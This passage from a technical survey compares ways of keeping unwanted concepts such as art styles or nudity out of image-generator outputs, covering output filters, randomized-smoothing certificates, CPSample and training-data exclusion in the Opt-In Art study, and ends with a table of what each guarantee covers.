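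Attackers can also search for images that the filter misses, which makes the 1% figure unreliable. Mansi and colleagues cite a study in which researchers bypassed Stable Diffusion's safety filter with most of the unsafe prompts they tested.

Researchers can certify that small changes to an input won't change a filter's verdict. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and uses the most common verdict. If that verdict leads by a large enough margin, no change below a certain size can reverse it. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends this to simultaneous changes to text and image. The tests used the safety classifier LLaVA-Guard and 400 cases in which the text and the image were each safe alone but unsafe together.

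The certificate shows that small changes to such a pair cannot switch the filter's label from "unsafe" to "safe", but not that the filter would label a newly generated unsafe image correctly.

Redrawing also takes computation, with about 2.1 drafts needed per released image in the first example. *CPSample* (2024) avoids redrawing by using a classifier during denoising to steer away from memorised training images. The paper argues that the result is similar to rejecting and redrawing, but the method is meant to prevent copies of training data, not to remove a broad concept.

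None of these limits applies once users of an openly released model delete the filter.

### Leaving the concept out of the training data

A model trained without a work is its own safe model, so it is near access-free for that work with k = 0. Any resemblance to the work is then accidental. For a style or a kind of object, however, excluding examples restricts only the training data, not how often the concept appears in generated images.

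In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested how far excluding art from the training data can prevent a model from imitating artists. They trained an image generator on 9.11 million photographs after removing images whose captions mentioned art or whose content resembled it. Because CLIP had been trained on pictures that included art, they also replaced its text encoder with BERT, which was trained only on text.

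The filtering missed some art. A manual check of 10,000 images found 315 with some form of art before filtering and about 71 afterwards. At that rate, roughly 65,000 such images remained in the full dataset, although the check found no paintings among the art that remained.

They then trained a small add-on to the model for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist. In a user study, 76.2% of participants judged the results closer to the artist's style than pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made when prompted with the artist's name. The researchers estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained artwork. Participants preferred the model trained on photographs only 31.5% of the time when it was compared with a method that transfers style from reference images and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its base.

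Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images had contributed most to individual generated pictures. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. The model had apparently learned much of what it needed from ordinary scenes, and learned from the paintings how to use that knowledge. The researchers warn that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles.

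Exclusion still made a difference, since someone had to supply the paintings and train the add-on. An online service can prevent this by not letting users fine-tune its model or supply reference images, but a developer who releases the weights can't. Exclusion may also reduce image quality. On captions from COCO, the photograph-only model had a Fréchet inception distance of 23.60, against 12.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (lower is better), although it had also trained on far fewer images and used less than a tenth of the computing time.

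A model may also combine things it has learned separately, without any fine-tuning. For example, it could draw nudity after learning how skin looks from portraits and how bodies look from photographs of swimmers. Removing every training image that could contribute to nudity would mean removing most pictures of people. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data (2023)* describes models that produce painting styles without any human art in their training data. It concludes that users of such models can be sure they are not infringing artists' copyright. That may be reasonable for copyright, which allows independent creation, but a developer who wants to keep a kind of image from appearing at all can't rely on leaving it out of the training data.

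### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Over which inputs | What we have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness (Vyas and colleagues) | The chance that an image resembles a given work, relative to a safe model | One image at a time, with a k that may depend on the prompt | The safe model never saw the work and rarely resembles it by accident |
| Clean-room protection (Cohen) | A user's chance of copying any protected work | All of that user's prompts together | Private training, data that doesn't repeat protected content, and a careful user |
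| Random sampling | The average detection rate | The distribution of the test prompts | The detector, and the match between test prompts and real ones |
| Certificate by Mansi and colleagues | The average rate at which the concept appears | Embeddings near the test prompts, along one linear direction | The measured error rates of two classifiers, and independent samples |
| Adversarial independence (Fu and colleagues) | The difference between images from prompts with and without the concept | The distribution of the training prompts | A discriminator as good as any possible one |
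| *Semantic Surgery* | A score for the concept's presence after the edit | Prompts that satisfy the theorem's assumptions | One direction captures the concept, and the score changes smoothly |
| *Shielded Diffusion* | The distance from listed images | Every prompt | The chosen distance reflects visual similarity |
| Output filter with one draft per request | The share of requests that lead to an image with the concept | Every prompt for which the filter's miss rate holds | The miss rate, and that users can't bypass the filter |
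| Certified filter (*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*) | Whether a change can reverse the filter's verdict | Small changes to a given text and image | The original verdict was right |
| Exclusion from the training data | What the model learned from, not what it draws | Every prompt, until someone fine-tunes the model | The process that removed the concept from the data |
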